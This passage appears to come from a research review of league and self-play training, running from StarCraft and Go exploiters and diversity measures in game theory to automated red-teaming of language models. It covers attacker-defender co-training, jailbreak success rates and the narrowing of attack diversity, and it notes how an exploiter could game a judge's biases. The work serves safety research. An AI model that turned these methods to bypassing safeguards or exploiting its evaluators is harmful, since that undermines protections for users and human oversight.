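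If one opponent in 30 happens to use a strategy that beats an agent, the agent loses one game and its rating barely changes. But someone who knows the strategy could win nearly every game. KataGo had this kind of weakness to the ring attack despite its excellent rating.

AlphaStar probably had such weaknesses. The professional player Grzegorz Komincz, known as MaNa, wrote after its release that "I can still spot some of the system's weaknesses". Huang and colleagues found published games in which top players had easily beaten AlphaStar with uncommon strategies such as the cannon rush, in which a player builds cannons next to the opponent's base early in the game. The league's test strategies had included a cannon rush, but doing well against one version of an attack did not guarantee a defence against the version that people played. Similarly, the trained KataGo defenders could stop some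 ring attacks but not others.

### Leagues with less computing power

In *TStarBot-X*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) at Tencent tried to reproduce the league on a smaller scale, with 288 GPUs, one map and only Zerg agents. AlphaStar's league processed training data about 50 times faster, although its agents had to learn all three races and several maps.

With AlphaStar's settings, the agents improved, but within five days the whole league relied on a few types of unit. Resetting the exploiters to the imitation model was a large part of the problem. AlphaStar's exploiters could catch up with the main agents within a day or two of a reset. Tencent's training was slower, so the same amount would have taken more than ten days, leaving the league with few exploiters. Shorter training periods produced exploiters too weak to find flaws in other agents.

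Han and colleagues therefore gave the exploiters a head start in three ways:

- Some started from one of six models, each trained on human games that featured a particular unit or strategy.
- Some inherited the weights of the past exploiter that did best against the main agent.
- Some inherited the weights of an exploiter that still won 20% to 50% of its games against the main agent, so that several lines of attack could develop side by side.

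The new league used a much wider range of units. Some of that variety came directly from the six starting models, so the comparison doesn't show how much came from the competition. Variety also may not be needed in Zerg games. The researchers found that AlphaStar's Zerg agent used the same four unit types in every published match against another Zerg player.

After 33 days, the main agent could beat almost every earlier agent more than half the time, and it lost only one game in short matches against three skilled human players. However, a strong exploiter can distort the agent it is meant to improve. One strong exploiter in the league walled off its base and then attacked from the air, and the main agent learned to treat every wall as a sign of that attack. For a while, it built defences against aircraft whenever an opponent walled off its base, before seeing any aircraft.

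In ROA-Star, a second Tencent system, Huang and colleagues made the exploiters' search more focused by adding exploiters that each practise one opening from human games until their next reset. Some start from the latest main agent and refine an opening that the main agent wins with, looking for flaws in its detailed play. Others start from the imitation model and practise an opening that the main agent rarely carries out properly. The agents also learn to predict the opponent's hidden strategy and earn a reward for scouting that improves the prediction.

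The researchers trained ROA-Star and their copy of AlphaStar for ten days with equal computing power, then tested both main agents against all the models from both leagues.

| | AlphaStar copy | ROA-Star |
|---|---|---|
| Worst win rate | 1% | 44% |
| Average win rate | 70.2% | 84.1% |
| Relative population performance | 21.6% | 78.4% |

The AlphaStar copy performed respectably on average, but one opponent beat it almost every time. DeepMind's original trained for longer and on a larger scale, so it may not have the same weakness.

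After ROA-Star had trained for 50 days, three professionals each played it 20 times on one map and were free to look for weaknesses. ROA-Star won 12 games against one of them and 10 against each of the other two. Its win rate was higher at first and fell as the professionals learned how it played. Huang and colleagues conclude that nobody found a strategy that beat it consistently. Twenty games may have been too few to find one, since the professionals' results were still improving.

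The ROA-Star paper describes the system as needing "orders of magnitude less resources" than AlphaStar, but its figures imply about a quarter as many training steps per agent. Each learning agent processed 11,000 steps per second, compared with 50,000 for AlphaStar, and ROA-Star trained for slightly longer.

### How far leagues have reached language models

AlphaStar's league ran 192,000 matches at once on 3,072 cores of specialised AI chips, with a network of 55 million weights playing each side. A language model with 8 billion weights is about 145 times as large, and a league has to store and run every frozen opponent. A match between language models may also involve a long conversation and a third model to judge it.

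Raj and Deb (2026), in *Hardening Agentic Web Populations Through Multi-Criterion Competitive Co-Evolution*, propose evolving a population of jailbreaks against a population of defences, such as system prompts and classifiers. They would evolve the two populations in turn and test each attack against every defence. They report no experiments and identify the amount of computation required as an open problem. With 50 attacks, 50 defences and 20 attempts per pair, a single generation would need 50,000 attempts. They suggest testing only a sample of the pairs or predicting some of the results with a model that needs less computation.

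Parts of the approach are already in use. OpenAI trained GPT-Red against many defenders, including past models, and DACE replays old attacks to its defender. Researchers have also adapted PSRO. The survey *Policy Space Response Oracles* (2024) cites a game-theoretic framework for red-teaming language models, and *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) uses language models to generate policies for multi-agent games.

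The most useful idea for safety training to borrow may be the exploiter that is regularly reset. The attacker that exposed D9's weakness in Go resembled a main exploiter after a reset, because it started from an early checkpoint and never played the intermediate defenders. In a league, the next defender would have trained on its games. Developers could save computing power by resetting attackers to a model that can already carry out many attacks, as Tencent did with its six starting models.

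Exploiters are riskier when a model judges who wins. The rules of StarCraft determine the winner, so an exploiter can succeed only by beating its opponent. In preference optimization, an exploiter could succeed by taking advantage of an error in the judge, for example by writing longer answers if the judge favours length. The main model would then often train against this exploiter and could learn the same behaviour, so the league would spread the error instead of correcting it. Before adding a winning exploiter to the league, developers would need to have people or a separate judge check its wins.

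## Whether competition keeps strategies diverse

A league stays varied partly because developers store its old agents and reset its exploiters. Whether competition would preserve variety without that help depends on the kind of variety. One model can vary its own outputs, like a player who mixes rock, paper and scissors. A population can contain several models that each play only one way. A lineage can change strategy from one generation to the next.

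A lineage that cycles from G1 to G2 to G3 and back varies over time, but at any moment it is one model with one strategy, so it lacks the protection of the equal mixture. A single model could provide that mixture by varying its play, or a developer could pick one of the three models at random for each game. Changes over time can still help a training partner, but only if the partner retains what it learned earlier.

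### Dice that evolve

Cyclic payoffs can keep a population varied because no strategy beats all the others. Kirkegaard and Sneppen (2022), in *Emerging Diversity in a Population of Evolving Intransitive Dice*, studied how far this goes when cycles have to arise by themselves. Each individual in their model is a die, and dice can beat one another in a circle:

| Die | Sides | Beats | Probability |
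|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 6 | B | 7/12 |
| B | 2, 2, 2, 5, 5, 5 | C | 7/12 |
| C | 1, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | A | 25/36 |

In the simulations, 10,000 individuals began with the same die. At each step, every individual attacked another at random, both rolled once, and the loser became a copy of the winner. Individuals with nearly identical dice did not fight. Each individual had a fixed chance of mutating, which raised or lowered one side of its die by 1. The sides of a die could not add up to more than those of a standard die, so no die could win just by having bigger numbers.

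Most sets of three random dice are not cyclic, and with fewer than 15 sides, less than about 20% are. But competition favours cyclic sets, because a die that dominates its rivals soon eliminates them, while the dice in a cycle keep one another from taking over.

At low mutation rates, one die and its near-copies still took over, because no mutant got far enough to reach a die that could beat them. At higher rates, many kinds coexisted and rose and fell in turn, mostly in cycles of five or fewer. Cyclic payoffs were therefore not enough in this well-mixed population, which also needed a supply of new variants to replace those that died out. (Bacteria on Petri dishes kept all three strains without such a supply, but there the competition was local.)

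Kirkegaard and Sneppen then let the mutation rate evolve. In a strict hierarchy, they argue, the best strategy gains nothing by changing, so mutation would fade away and variety with it. With dice, fast mutation can be an advantage. In one contest, a slowly mutating population led at first because fewer of its members turned into worse dice. The fast-mutating population then found a winning die and wiped out the slow one after 130 steps.

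Most populations of 9- or 14-sided dice kept a high mutation rate and many kinds of dice for a long time, but some suddenly collapsed. Once the mutation rate started to fall, the population produced fewer dice that could beat the leading one, which made a low rate even more advantageous. Raising the rate again in half of a collapsed population usually did not restore the variety.

The closest equivalent to mutation in a language model is the randomness in how it picks words, and reinforcement learning tends to reduce that randomness. If the same feedback occurs in language models, a model that has narrowed its range of strategies will rarely try anything unusual enough to teach it something new.

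### Measuring what a strategy adds

To measure diversity, researchers usually compare payoff profiles, which list a strategy's results against each opponent. With 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, rock's profile against rock, paper and scissors is (0, −1, 1), paper's is (1, 0, −1) and scissors' is (−1, 1, 0). A population can produce other profiles by mixing its members, and Balduzzi and colleagues call the full set of profiles the population's gamescape. The gamescape is a point for rock alone, a line segment for rock and paper, and a triangle for all three.

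*Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games* (Perez Nieves, Yang and colleagues, 2021) measures a population's diversity as the average size of a subset drawn at random from it. The probability of drawing a given subset is proportional to the squared volume of the box that its members' profiles span, which is a determinant. Two strategies with the same profile span no area, so they never appear in a subset together.

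For rock and paper, the empty subset has weight 1, each strategy alone has weight 2 and the pair has weight 3. The average size is (2 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 2)/8 = 1.25. For larger populations, the same number comes from the formula

diversity = Σ λ/(1 + λ)

where M is the matrix whose rows are the profiles and the λ are the eigenvalues of MMᵀ.

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games*, instead measure a new strategy's contribution as the squared distance from its profile to the nearest point of the existing gamescape. The table shows all three measures for populations that face rock, paper and scissors.

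| Population | Gamescape | Determinant measure | Squared distance of the newest member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | point | 0.67 | |
| Rock and a copy of rock | same point | 0.80 | 0 |
| Rock and paper | line segment | 1.25 | 6 |
| Rock, paper and scissors | triangle | 1.50 | 4.5 |

The determinant measure increases slightly when an exact copy of a strategy is added, even though the copy adds no diversity. It is still much better than counting distinct strategies. Perez Nieves and colleagues give the example of one player who chooses rock 99% of the time and scissors 1%, and another who chooses rock 98% of the time and scissors 2%. A count would treat these as two separate strategies, although the second hardly adds to the first.

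### Differences that do not help

Strategies can look different and still have the same strengths and weaknesses. Measuring diversity by code, for example, would not have shown that Kumar and colleagues' Core War champions converged in behaviour.

Payoff profiles can mislead too, because they depend on which opponents are in the table. In *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) prove that a larger gamescape is neither necessary nor sufficient for a population to be harder to exploit. They also warn that rewarding a larger gamescape can encourage a player to lose on purpose, since losing produces an unusual profile.

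For example, suppose that players of rock-paper-scissors can also resign, which always loses, and that the only opponent in the table is rock. Mixing paper with resigning can produce any average payoff from −1 to 1, a larger gamescape than mixing paper with rock, which can produce only 0 to 1. But any mixture of paper and resigning loses a full point per game to scissors, while the right mixture of paper and rock loses at most a third of a point per game on average against any opponent.

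Yao and colleagues propose measuring how far a new policy's choices are from every mixture of the existing policies, regardless of payoffs. Adding a policy that is new in this sense cannot make the population's best mixture more exploitable. This guarantee is weak, because a policy of resigning would also count as new, and adding it would neither harm nor help the population. Diversity-seeking methods therefore add a novelty bonus to the ordinary reward for winning.

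### Diversity-seeking training in test games

Researchers have mostly tested diversity bonuses in policy-space response oracles (PSRO). With such a bonus, each new policy must beat the mixture of earlier ones and also make the population more diverse.

Perez Nieves and colleagues tested their determinant bonus on payoff tables from 28 games, including one for 888 StarCraft agents from AlphaStar's training. With fewer than 50 policies, their method brought exploitability close to zero on the StarCraft table, while the other methods levelled off at higher values. Their method also brought exploitability close to zero in nearly all the other games. But they were searching for mixtures within a finished table, which is much easier than training new StarCraft agents.

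Yao and colleagues trained policies for Goofspiel, a card game with simultaneous bids. These won 58% of games against policies from ordinary PSRO and 63% against policies from a version that trains several best responses in parallel. In Leduc, a small poker game, their method reduced exploitability faster than the alternatives.

The benefit is less clear in a test game where each player picks a point on a plane with seven humps and has to cover all of them to avoid exploitation. Liu, Jia and colleagues report these results:

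| Method | Exploitability |
|---|---|
| PSRO | 0.55 |
| Parallel PSRO | 0.13 |
| Parallel PSRO, bonus for different results | 0.14 |
| Parallel PSRO, bonus for different behaviour | 0.41 |
| Parallel PSRO, both bonuses | 0.13 |

Training in parallel accounts for the whole improvement. Rewarding different behaviour alone made the outcome worse, although the resulting population was not much worse. Against the strongest test opponent, the population's best possible mixture scored −0.126, compared with −0.125 without a bonus and −0.122 with both bonuses. The method had apparently found useful policies but combined them badly.

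A poorly chosen form of diversity can also stop progress. Balduzzi and colleagues had proposed training each policy only against opponents it already beats, to amplify its strengths. Perez Nieves and colleagues describe a game where this fails: rock-paper-scissors with a fourth strategy that beats the other three by a small margin. Rock trains only against scissors, and the best response to scissors is rock, so rock never changes. The same happens to paper and scissors, so the method never finds the fourth strategy.

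### Do the language-model studies disagree?

The form of the reward affects whether an attacker trained against a language model keeps its attacks varied. If the defender does not change, the attacker's average reward is the average success rate of its attacks, weighted by how often it uses each, so it can always do at least as well by using only its most successful attack. A defender that learns will change which attack is best, but at each moment the reward still favours concentrating on the current best one. Joint training should therefore produce variety over time, but the attacker will keep a varied set of attacks at any one time only if the defender learns to block attacks faster than the attacker can concentrate on them.

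Self-RedTeam, a self-play method by Liu and colleagues, produced attacks that were 17.8% more diverse than those of an attacker trained against a frozen defender. They measured diversity with embeddings, which place texts with similar meanings close together. A language model also sorted the attacks into 35 known tactics. One tactic made up 86.3% of the attacks from the attacker trained against a frozen defender, while no tactic exceeded 30% in self-play.

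Diversity depended on more than joint training. Liu and colleagues also trained both roles together without letting the model reason privately before writing, and this version's attacks were the least diverse of all.

Bullwinkel and colleagues reported the opposite tendency, with attackers narrowing to a few approaches. They trained the attackers with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores each attack relative to others written for the same request. But their diversity figures come from attackers trained against a fixed model, GPT-4.1, so the results are closer to Liu and colleagues' attacker-only runs, in which the attacks also became less varied.

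The researchers compared ways of preventing entropy collapse. A bonus for less predictable wording raised embedding diversity from 0.30 to 0.34 but cut the attack success rate from 84% to 73%. Another method kept the randomness of word choice stable and left diversity at 0.30. The researchers read the attacks and found that both methods mostly reworded the same few strategies. The attacker's reward may have contributed, because part of it depended on following a prescribed strategy.

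Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, directly measured how much less varied an attacker's attacks became during joint training with a separate defender. In three runs, the attacker went through 24 updates and the defender through 12, and the attacker earned a reward only for success. Tava measured variety as the average distance between embeddings of attacks written for the same request. By the end of training, this distance had fallen to 63%, 61% and 63% of the untrained attacker's. The share of requests for which the first attack succeeded had risen from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%.

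In two runs, variety rose to 141% and 166% of its initial level before declining. The attacks had also grown longer, and longer attacks tend to have more similar embeddings. Length explains only part of the loss, because when Tava compared attacks of similar length, the attackers had kept 68% to 72% of their initial variety. By the end of one run, a single family of approaches accounted for 79% of successes, while in another no family exceeded 32%. Yet attacks on the same request had become about equally similar in both runs.

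These runs had no frozen defender for comparison. Tava added one in a follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), along with a run in which the attacker learned at half speed. The table shows the percentage of its initial variety that each attacker kept and the percentage of its attacks that succeeded against the untrained defender.

| | Learning defender | Frozen defender | Learning defender, half speed |
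|---|---|---|---|
| Variety after 12 updates | 89.1 | 49.6 | 99.5 |
| Success after 12 updates | 50.0 | 61.1 | 16.3 |
| Variety after 24 updates | 55.2 | 51.9 | 70.5 |
| Success after 24 updates | 83.7 | 67.3 | 53.4 |

After 12 updates, the attacker facing a learning defender was much more varied, which agrees with Liu and colleagues. By 24 updates, the difference had almost disappeared, so a learning defender seems to have delayed the loss of variety without preventing it. The attacker that learned more slowly kept more variety, but perhaps only because it had made less progress.

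Each condition had one run, so chance could explain some of the delay. The runs with learning and frozen defenders already differed at the second update, before the defender had learned anything. The frozen-defender run also had two exceptionally large early updates. Even so, the gap after 12 updates is large compared with the differences among Tava's three earlier runs at that stage.

The follow-up also points to the success-only reward as the likely cause. In all 72 updates from the earlier runs, successful attacks were more alike than attacks overall. In all three new runs, attacks that most resembled a success from the previous round succeeded 13 to 14 percentage points more often than others over the first 12 updates. This advantage was just as large with a frozen defender, so an attacker that repeats what worked will produce less varied attacks whether or not its opponent adapts.

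The studies differ in what they compared:

| Study | Defender | Attacker's reward | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | same model, learning | success, keeping the request's intent, format | attacker with a frozen defender |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, diversity test | GPT-4.1, frozen | success, following a set strategy | attackers with other controls on randomness |
| Tava, three runs | separate model, learning | success only | untrained attacker |
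| Tava, follow-up | separate model, learning or frozen | success only | untrained attacker and each other |

Most of the conflict comes from using different baselines. A jointly trained attacker can be more varied than one trained alone and still less varied than it was at the start.

The studies also measure diversity differently. Liu and colleagues compared attacks on many different requests, so an attacker counts as narrow if it drifts towards the same topic whatever the request. Tava's main measure compares only attacks on the same request. In the follow-up, the average distance between attacks on different requests after 24 updates was 0.136 with a learning defender and 0.124 with a frozen one. This 10% advantage for joint training is in the same direction as Self-RedTeam's 17.8%, but it comes from only one run of each condition.

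Liu and colleagues found that variety stayed high throughout self-play, whereas in Tava's runs it eventually fell. The strength of the defender could explain this difference. In Self-RedTeam the defender improved and the attacker succeeded less often, so the attacker gained less from repeating old attacks. Tava's defender received only about 12 small training steps per update, and 57% to 65% of attacks still succeeded against it at the end, so the attacker had little pressure to change strategies. OpenAI also observed that GPT-Red's attackers kept reusing strategies against a defender that did not learn, which fits this explanation. Private reasoning and the extra reward terms in Self-RedTeam could also have helped keep variety high. Varying the amount of defender training while holding the models and rewards fixed, with several runs per condition, would separate these explanations.

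### What variety is worth

A varied attacker shows a defender more kinds of failure in the same number of attacks. If an approach makes up 25% of an attacker's output, 11 attacks give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the attacker's range narrows and that share falls to 1%, the same chance takes 299 attacks.

Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect that training on narrow attacks left their defender vulnerable to others. After training with the larger attacker, it failed on 4.7% of HarmBench attacks but on 24.0% of a collection of jailbreaks shared online. They did not test whether a more varied attacker would have eliminated this difference.

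An attacker may still succeed often after narrowing to a few kinds of attack. A 14-billion-parameter attacker, using a single message per attack, succeeded on 69% to 78% of requests from one benchmark against three models it had never trained with. Many models evidently share the weaknesses it had found, so a high success rate on new models doesn't prove that an attacker covers many kinds of failure.

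Rewarding variety directly can help keep strategies diverse, but it can also destabilize training. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) added a reward for attacks that differed from a set of reference attacks. Attacks then succeeded slightly less often on the kinds of task used in training but more often on other kinds, and the successful attacks were more varied. The same reward made training collapse under some settings, including those that had worked best without it.

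More variety also requires more checking. A developer who deploys several defenders at random has to check each one, because the group can do well on average even if one member has a serious weakness. Varied attacks add to the checking because an automatic judge is most likely to misjudge an attack's success when the text is unusual.

Much of this work may go into differences that don't matter. The language-model studies measured variety by wording, meaning or type of tactic, none of which shows whether two attacks exploit different weaknesses. The payoff profiles used in games would be a better guide. Developers could try each attack on several defenders and group the attacks by which defenders they beat. Trying 1,000 attacks once on each of nine defenders would take 9,000 attempts, and more if results vary between attempts. Attacks with the same profile could still exploit different weaknesses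 that these nine defenders share, so developers would need to repeat the grouping as they train new defenders.
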